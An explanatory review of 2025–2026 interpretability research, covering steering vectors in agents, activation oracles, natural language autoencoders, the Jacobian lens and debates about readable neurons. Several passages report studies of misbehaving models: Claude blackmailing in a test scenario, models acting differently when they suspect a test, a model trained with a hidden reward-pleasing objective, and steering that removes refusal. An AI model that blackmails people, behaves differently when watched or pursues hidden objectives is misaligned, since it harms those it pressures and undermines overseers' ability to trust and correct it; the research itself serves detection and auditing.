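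### From chat to agents

Researchers usually choose a vector's strength by testing single replies in chat. Companies increasingly use the same models as agents, which work through many steps, call software tools and read the results. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measures how the required strength differs between chat and agent use. Pinto steered models to refuse requests or to stop refusing them, first in chat and then as agents with simulated tools. For each setting, Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the results at many strengths and found the strength that gave half the full effect.

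| Model and aim | Half effect in chat | Half effect as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 |

The units differ between models, so the numbers can only be compared within each row. Llama needed stronger steering as an agent, while OLMo, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma needed weaker steering, and the smaller Qwen model showed no clear change. The increase for Llama is the least certain of these shifts, because it was indistinguishable from zero under a stricter choice of data points.

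The fitted curves levelled off at almost the same height in chat and in agents, so the vectors still worked in agents. However, the strength they required changed. At a strength of 10, for example, the vector against refusal in Qwen2.5 7B had less than half of its full effect in chat but more than half in an agent. A setting that seems mild in chat could therefore remove much of an agent's tendency to refuse.

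Earlier work measured how well steering transfers from chat to agents by dividing the effect in agents by the effect in chat at one strength. Pinto found that this ratio can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on the strength chosen. For the vector that increases refusal in Qwen2.5 7B, the ratio fell from 10 at a low strength to 0.8 at a high one. At the low strength, steering had begun to work in the agent but hardly at all in chat, while at the high strength both effects were close to their maximum.

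Pinto also tried to predict the shift in advance, but the predictions failed on new data. For now, developers have to measure the whole curve again in the setting where they plan to use the vector, and check that the output still makes sense. In one excluded case, OLMo's answers became incoherent at high strengths, which distorted the fitted curve and made OLMo appear to need far stronger steering as an agent.

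### What an effect shows about the model

A successful steering experiment shows that adding a vector changes the output, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour. In the earlier example, the score difference between a cheerful and a gloomy answer had the gradient (0.4, −0.1). Adding either (2, 0) or (0, −8) would raise the difference by 0.8, although the two vectors are perpendicular. An experimenter who tried only one of them might conclude that it was the model's direction for cheerfulness.

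In real models too, Braun and colleagues found that seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that steered about equally well but often pointed in quite different directions, so they can't all be the one direction the model uses. An edit can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive, as in the patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

A stronger case needs evidence from the model without steering, and Sofroniew and colleagues have some. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, "desperate" activity was higher on the prompts that led to more blackmail, even before the model started its answer. Together with the steering results, this makes it plausible that the direction contributes to the behaviour in ordinary use. But six prompts is a small sample, and a prompt that describes a more threatening situation could increase both the activity and the blackmail without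 the first causing the second.

Subtracting the vector reduced blackmail from 22 percent to zero, but this doesn't settle the question either, because it subtracts the same amount at every token. Where the model had represented no desperation, this can push activations towards an opposite state. A more precise test would remove only the desperation present on each token and check whether the more threatening prompts still led to more blackmail.

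## 2026: reading internal states as words

Steering vectors cover only concepts that researchers choose in advance, while feature dictionaries produce thousands or millions of latents that they must label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic wrote that tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". Starting in late 2025, several groups built tools that turn an activation directly into words. Their descriptions are much easier to read, but can be fluent and still wrong.

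### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to take a model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles for four models, extending an earlier method called LatentQA. The prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" If v is the activation they want to read and h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, they replace h in an early layer with

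h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This is steering with v scaled to the length of h, which lets one oracle read activations of very different lengths, including differences between two activations.

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. These prediction examples need no labels, so they can be made from any text.

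Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on secrets that were not in the text. Another group had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. When the secret was a hidden instruction, the oracle's lead was smaller, 59 percent to 52 percent.

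An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing much about the model. Activations preserve a lot of the surrounding text, so the oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

One of the 2025 tests addressed this problem with facts that the text did not contain. Researchers trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then recorded the models' activations on prompts that gave only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models answered correctly about 14 percent of the time, up from 5 percent without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent. The oracles therefore recovered some of the facts from the activations but missed most of them.

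They also gave many wrong answers without any sign of doubt, because they had not been trained to express uncertainty. An oracle does not show how it reached an answer, so its users have a second network to interpret.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Oracles learn partly from questions with known answers, which researchers rarely have for a model's plans or suspicions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needed no such answers. Their method works like a sparse autoencoder with a written description in place of the list of latent strengths. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces an estimate ĥ(z). Training minimises

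‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it leads to a low error.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. To discourage this, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text leading up to each activation, trained both networks on the summaries first, and later penalised the verbalizer for changing its writing too much. Training on the summaries alone produced reconstructions that explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Full training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

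To test whether the descriptions are relevant to the model's behaviour, the team returned to the couplet about the carrot, now with Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half of the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. The description therefore contained some information relevant to the model's plan, but it also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

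Researchers can check a description's claims about the input against the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the text's theme. For example, a description might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

This check doesn't work for claims about what the model is thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model's computation involved dogs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence for such claims. Descriptions were more likely to mention being tested when the text was an evaluation than when it was a real conversation, and they became less likely to do so after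 the team made the evaluations more realistic.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native speaker of that language. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and the team confirmed that these were the cause. AI agents using the descriptions were also better than agents with other tools at finding the cause of misbehaviour in the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. They could succeed without the model's training data, which some earlier audits had needed.

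### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens produces only a ranked list of tokens, mostly words or parts of words, but it calculates the list from the model itself, without a second network that could add false details.

A Jacobian extends the gradient from the steering example to many outputs, listing how fast each one rises with each entry of an activation. Here the outputs are the entries of the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The rates vary with the text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 passages. For layer ℓ, with t as the token where the activation occurs and t′ as the same or a later token, the lens is

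J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The averaging keeps an activation's general tendency to make the model say certain words and removes much of what is specific to one text. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step, which rescales the result and scores every token in the vocabulary:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the final step directly. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the final step scores "ant" by the first and "spider" by the second. If the later layers swap the entries, a middle-layer activation of (2, 0.5) will mostly promote "spider", but the logit lens ranks "ant" higher. Multiplying by J_ℓ first gives (0.5, 2), so the J-lens ranks "spider" higher. On prompts where Gurnee and colleagues knew which intermediate concept the model had to compute, the J-lens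 found that concept more reliably than the logit lens, though the advantage was modest on some tasks.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these vectors can rebuild practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few vectors can build with strengths of zero or more:

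c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

They usually set k to at most 25, about the number of vectors meaningfully active on a typical token in the middle layers. The J-space component of an activation is the combination closest to it. These components account for less than 10 percent of the variance in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

The sum resembles a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, but an autoencoder learns its directions from activations, while the J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each J-lens direction therefore has a name, though not necessarily an informative one. An autoencoder's dictionary can also have latents for patterns without a name, which the J-lens would probably miss. One example is the base64 latent that fired on encoded readable text. Researchers can apply the lens to any direction, including those that neurons write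 to the residual stream.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the work and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, expects dictionaries to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, but also many more unimportant ones. The lens takes far fewer resources to build. Nanda's team made one for a model with 397 billion weights in about an hour, using four prompts, and it did reasonably well in light testing.

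### From spider to ant

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else the same. For example, an activation with 2 units of "spider" and 0.3 of "ant" would end up with 0.3 of "spider" and 2 of "ant". After the swap, the model answered "6".

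On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap made the predicted answer the most likely one in 70 percent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent for Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8", and that the "spider" vector doesn't work only because it overlaps with the vector for "8".

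Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. The researchers derived directions for intermediate concepts by subtracting average activations, without using the lens. They split each direction into a J-space component, which typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, and the remainder. The table gives the results on 90 prompts.

| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
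|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors | 60% |
| Only the J-space component | 61% |
| Only the remainder | 28% |
| Only the remainder, with the J-space component held fixed | 6% |

The J-space component had more than twice the effect of the remainder despite being much smaller. The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes four prompts about France. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" in Claude's internal state, Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. The same edit changed all four answers, which suggests that Claude does not keep a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

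The edits succeeded less often across a wider range of concepts. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer came first in 76, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. The edits worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the edit. The model may compute with those concepts elsewhere, or the single-token vectors may match them poorly.

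### What the model can do without the J-space

To suppress the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was already likely to write next, so that the edit would mainly affect the model's reasoning.

The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the strongest edit, and its summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

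The same fact can pass through the J-space for one task and bypass it for another. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

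The researchers found a similar difference with character counts. While the model was breaking lines at the right width, the lens showed no numbers, and editing the count had no effect. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might likewise bypass the J-space, so a lens that shows nothing suspicious does not prove that a model is safe.

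### Injected concepts and suspected tests

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic studied whether models can detect a concept researchers have injected into their activations. Karvonen and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that models can sometimes report that they are being steered and describe the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues adapted the experiment by telling Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and adding one J-lens vector while it read the question. The model named the injected concept in most trials. When they added the vector for "lightning", for example, the model didn't write the word until it described the thought. When they injected only the part of a concept's direction outside the J-space, the model rarely reported the concept, even at several times the strength.

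When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, it was most likely to name an elephant, although nobody had injected one. A correct name is therefore not enough to show that a model detected an injection. Researchers also need to check how often it reports an injection when there is none.

The lens has also helped find thoughts that a model does not report. In the blackmail scenario, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for about 30 such words from Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. This suggests that suspecting a test had helped prevent blackmail, though the model still refused in most runs. Nanda is more cautious, because the edit may only stop the model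 from writing words such as "test", and what it writes affects what it does next.

A model with a known hidden objective offers a better check on the readings. In the model that Marks and colleagues trained to please reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared in a version without the objective. Nanda was impressed but noted that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, so ordinary models may be harder to read.

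### Missing words and noisy layers

Many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears in the lens as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also leaves out how the concepts relate. The available words also depend on the tokenizer. In Qwen, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases, Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and poems. An English-language model might represent the same thing but have no token that reveals it.

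In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Those layers may not yet contain concepts the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian may be too crude to find them. Even in later layers, the researchers cannot make sense of some readings.

In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version called the J++ lens. Some token positions add very noisy rates to the ordinary average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and combines the results using learned weights that mostly discard groups that produce poor readings. It found intermediate steps more reliably in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

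### Does the J-space simply follow from training?

Nanda argues that researchers should expect something like the J-space to develop. A model that answers a two-step question without writing anything down has to store the intermediate result. If many parts of the network produce or use the same concept, a shared direction is more efficient than a separate one for each. For example, a model reading "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" even though the text may never mention the sport. Training also rewards the model for predicting words. A stored concept often leads to the matching word later, so its direction may gradually align with the one that promotes that word.

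This would explain why the lens works, but not how much of a model's reasoning depends on the J-space. Researchers can only learn that from experiments such as the swaps. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise a related objection in their commentary. Gurnee and colleagues found that many parts of the network respond strongly to J-lens vectors, but Butlin and his co-authors argue that this is less surprising because the method selects directions that influence the output. They still consider the overall finding far from trivial.

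Gurnee and colleagues used training to test the link between speech and reasoning. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. On later tasks without interruptions, its average dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The improvement evidently depended on those vectors, but Nanda thinks other theories could also have predicted it.

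Nanda's team also tried to reproduce the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B. They succeeded with multilingual prompts and misspelled words, but failed with poetry and arithmetic. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those trials did not confirm the spider result. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and that Qwen is a weaker model. He is persuaded that models have a shared store of intermediate results, which the J-lens finds only approximately.

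### The comparison with a global workspace

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which specialised systems work mostly in parallel and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. People can report that information and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with this function but take no position on whether models have experiences.

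Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace in their limited capacity, their role in reporting, and their use by many processes. They also point to differences. The brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Human working memory holds three or four items, far fewer than 25 active vectors. But many of those vectors may together stand for one idea, and when Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six words remained in the J-space at a time.

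Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a concept enters the J-space all at once, as the theory predicts for the brain. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement didn't use the J-lens, so it is also some evidence that the change from noisy to readable layers reflects the model itself.

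Butlin and co-authors think there is strong evidence that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report, but weaker evidence that these representations form a single workspace. Concepts used in arithmetic, for instance, might become available through a different mechanism from those used in creative writing. Knowing what causes a concept to enter the J-space would help settle this, but Gurnee and colleagues have not yet found the cause.

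## Late 2026: the case for going back to neurons

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders largely because they had come to believe that individual neurons were too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mistaken. He had helped establish it by co-authoring *Zoom In*, the 2020 study of InceptionV1, and by founding the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 could explain fewer than 2 percent of GPT-2's neurons well.

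The essay, which Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, claims that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. It also claims that superposition, the storage of more features than neurons in overlapping directions, was the wrong explanation for the neurons that looked tangled. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other, because a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had pointed out.

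### The car and the cat again

In 2020, Olah and colleagues could not find a property that explained why one InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape they share, according to a 2026 report on the news site Newsroom America. Images that contain the shape but no cat or car would test this.

The other famous example was a circuit in which a clean car detector fed into several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata had taken this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also says it was the only such circuit he saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

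He attributes the circuit to ordinary generalisation and composition. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread treats composition and superposition as two ways of spreading a concept over several neurons. In composition, each neuron represents something the concept involves, such as the wheels or windows of a car. In superposition, the neurons may also represent things unrelated to the concept.

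Cammarata's new experiments give stronger evidence than the rereading. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were. The network also stayed broadly interpretable when he varied its size by a factor of 300. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large version might have several neurons for specific kinds.

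The toy model of superposition would predict a different result, because when it has too few neurons for its features and the features are rare, it stores unrelated features together instead of merging similar ones. The improvements Cammarata used were meant to help deep layers learn, not to make neurons readable. Even so, counting readable neurons cannot rule out that the network also stores information in combinations of neurons, as models with softmax linear units apparently did in 2022.

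*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image network, principal components of the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's account of newer networks, because AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the later improvements. But it does suggest that whether neurons are readable depends on the architecture.

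### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata argues that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron begins to respond to cases related to those it already detects, and later to cases related to the new ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Following the neuron through training shows that "diy" links the letter pair to the phrase, which would seem unrelated to anyone who saw only the finished neuron.

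Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and tracked the least readable neurons he could find as the network trained. They too had begun responding to neighbouring features.

Under superposition, a network can put two features on one neuron just because they seldom interfere, so researchers can learn almost nothing from the pairing about what the features mean. If Cammarata is right, researchers can recover how the two features came to share a neuron. The weakness of this idea is that a few small steps can connect almost any two meanings, so a rater who expects a link may find one even when the pairing arose by chance.

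### The two sides of a gated neuron

Cammarata's main estimate for language models counts "neuron poles" instead of neurons. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, but many current models, including the Qwen3 family, have gated neurons, whose output can have either sign. If x is the input from the residual stream, a gated neuron takes two dot products, g · x (the gate reading) and u · x (the up reading), and has the activation

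a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z). This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream.

| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The gate is open in the top two rows and nearly closed in the others. When it is open, the sign of the up reading determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of w. Adding and subtracting push later layers in opposite directions, and different kinds of text can cause them. If a neuron has strong positive activations on one topic and strong negative ones on another, it will seem polysemantic to someone who pools the two, although later layers can distinguish them by sign.

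Reading the poles separately therefore makes sense, but it also affects the dispute about superposition. In the smallest toy model, two features shared one dimension as the directions 1 and −1, which Elhage and colleagues counted as superposition. A layer whose neurons have unrelated meanings at their two poles likewise represents more features than it has neurons, but a count of clean poles doesn't show this.

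### The 90 percent estimate

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and they do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. They found similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3.

The estimate depends on how weak an activation the researchers include. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. One for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts such cases as related, and says that including weak activations mostly adds related meanings instead of making a neuron unreadable. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, using strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, which is an easier standard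 to meet than having one main role.

Imperfect tools can also make a neuron seem less interpretable than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The auditing tool used only the preceding text, so it didn't show that the neuron was helping to predict the next word.

Cammarata says readers should treat the 90 percent as rough, and that he included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more than how many neurons pass a threshold.

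### Goodfire's measurements

In November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues including Cammarata, followed the essay with measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

One test of sparsity kept the strongest 7.8 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts on each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, making the correct token about 6 percent less likely on a typical prediction. The result doesn't mean that 92 percent of the model's neurons could be removed, because the strongest neurons change from token to token. It also doesn't show that the strong activations are monosemantic, because a neuron can fire rarely but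 for several unrelated reasons.

To study those reasons, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped the resulting circuits into "modes", the distinct roles a neuron plays. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. Because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", people could disagree about whether the tornado mode is an offshoot or makes the neuron polysemantic.

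AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is an easy test. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, the description "US states" would separate most of them from random text, but not from passages about Utah. Accuracy also doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron responds to, because an accurate description could list four unrelated ones.

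The simulation test is harder to pass, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then put simulated activations in its place. In the range of strong activations, the simulations restored 73 percent of the damage that the researchers estimated could be restored. If an ablation did 10 units of damage and 8 were restorable, the simulation would repair about 5.8. Because the comparison is with a neuron set to zero, even a simulation that found the right tokens and assigned them a typical strength could recover part of the damage.

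In another test, models used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something that drives the neuron. But the test requires only one correct trigger, so a description could pass while missing the neuron's other modes.

Most of these claims concern strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues found that these activations influence later computation the most and that descriptions fit them best. They conclude that short descriptions can capture a neuron's few important roles, but accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

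### The same test on 23 models

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that the sparsity result came from a single model, and reversed the test. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 percent, instead of fixing the share of neurons, and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. The table gives the results for four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

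| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. We can infer little from this about whether each neuron has one meaning, since a larger model may simply recognise more concepts in the same text. But the increase makes it daunting to explain even one token fully. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 235 latents per token, although it lost much more of the model's behaviour.

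The Goodfire figure of 7.8 percent also left out the shared expert, a part of each layer that processes every token and that the test did not change. Once inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons as kept, the share rose to about 18 percent. When the study ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss limit.

A router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will respond mostly to legal text, whether or not they would also respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The check has not yet been run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's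 choice depends much less on the token itself.

Neurons can still be useful for studying circuits. As inneratom-ai notes, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model.

### Judging neurons by what they write

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, approached the question from the output side in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined three common objections to using neurons for interpretability: single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

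A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B illustrates their answer to the first objection. It is active both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the relevant vector is −w. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

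Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to list the words that neurons' output vectors promote. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If each neuron routinely helped to write several unrelated features, its output vector should be a mixture of them, so this result is some of the best evidence against that idea.

The standard is lenient in other ways. It treats "John" as one concept, although the text uses the name for both a piece of software and an apostle. It doesn't count a neuron as polysemantic if its positive and negative activations write unrelated things, since the two never occur at once. The J-lens can also miss a second concept that has no single-word name, and its readings are mostly noise in the early layers.

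To test the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. On the third objection, they confirmed that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, as one would expect from composition.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in particular contexts. Neurons selected for a purpose steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits a familiar pattern in which methods that use labelled examples do better when such examples are available.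 Neurons are still a practical alternative to a dictionary because they need no extra training.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, the comparison suggested that most of the methods they tested had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

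### Why the 2023 ratings were so low

In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. This is compatible with the 2026 results because the two sets of tests differ in almost every way.

The most important difference is probably the range of activations. The rater in 2023 saw weak as well as strong activations, whereas the 2026 studies concentrate on the top of the range, where even polysemantic neurons often seem to have a single meaning. They do so because strong activations have most of the effect on the model's output, and defenders of dictionaries made the same argument about the Golden Gate Bridge latent. As a result, dictionaries and neurons have not been tested on the same range of activations.

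The tools have also improved. In 2023, a person or a model wrote an explanation after seeing some examples. In 2026, agents could form a hypothesis, write new text to test it, trace a neuron's connections, and interpret its positive and negative activations separately. The standard for success also changed. The 2023 rubric gave credit for a specific interpretation, while Cammarata's looser idea of what counts as one concept allows a neuron to have a main function and several offshoots.

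Differences between the models also matter, but Cammarata cannot easily use size alone as an explanation, because he found that small image networks had coarse neurons rather than arbitrary ones. One neuron in the 2023 model fired on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which don't look like one coarse concept. Bricken and colleagues had already shown that cross-entropy training can favour such neurons without any superposition. If that happened here, Cammarata could be wrong about how readable small language models are but right that superposition is not the cause.

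### Neurons and the residual stream

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) writes that she expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer that is close to full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons.

One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Another is that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method for analysing a model's weights, which found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons.

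If Linsefors is right, readable neurons would not replace dictionaries. Many of the best-known dictionaries describe the residual stream, which has no special axes and no neurons to read. Researchers could use neurons to see what each MLP adds to the stream, but they would still need other tools to find out what the stream contains at a given point, including what attention has moved there.

### The critics, and tests that could settle the dispute

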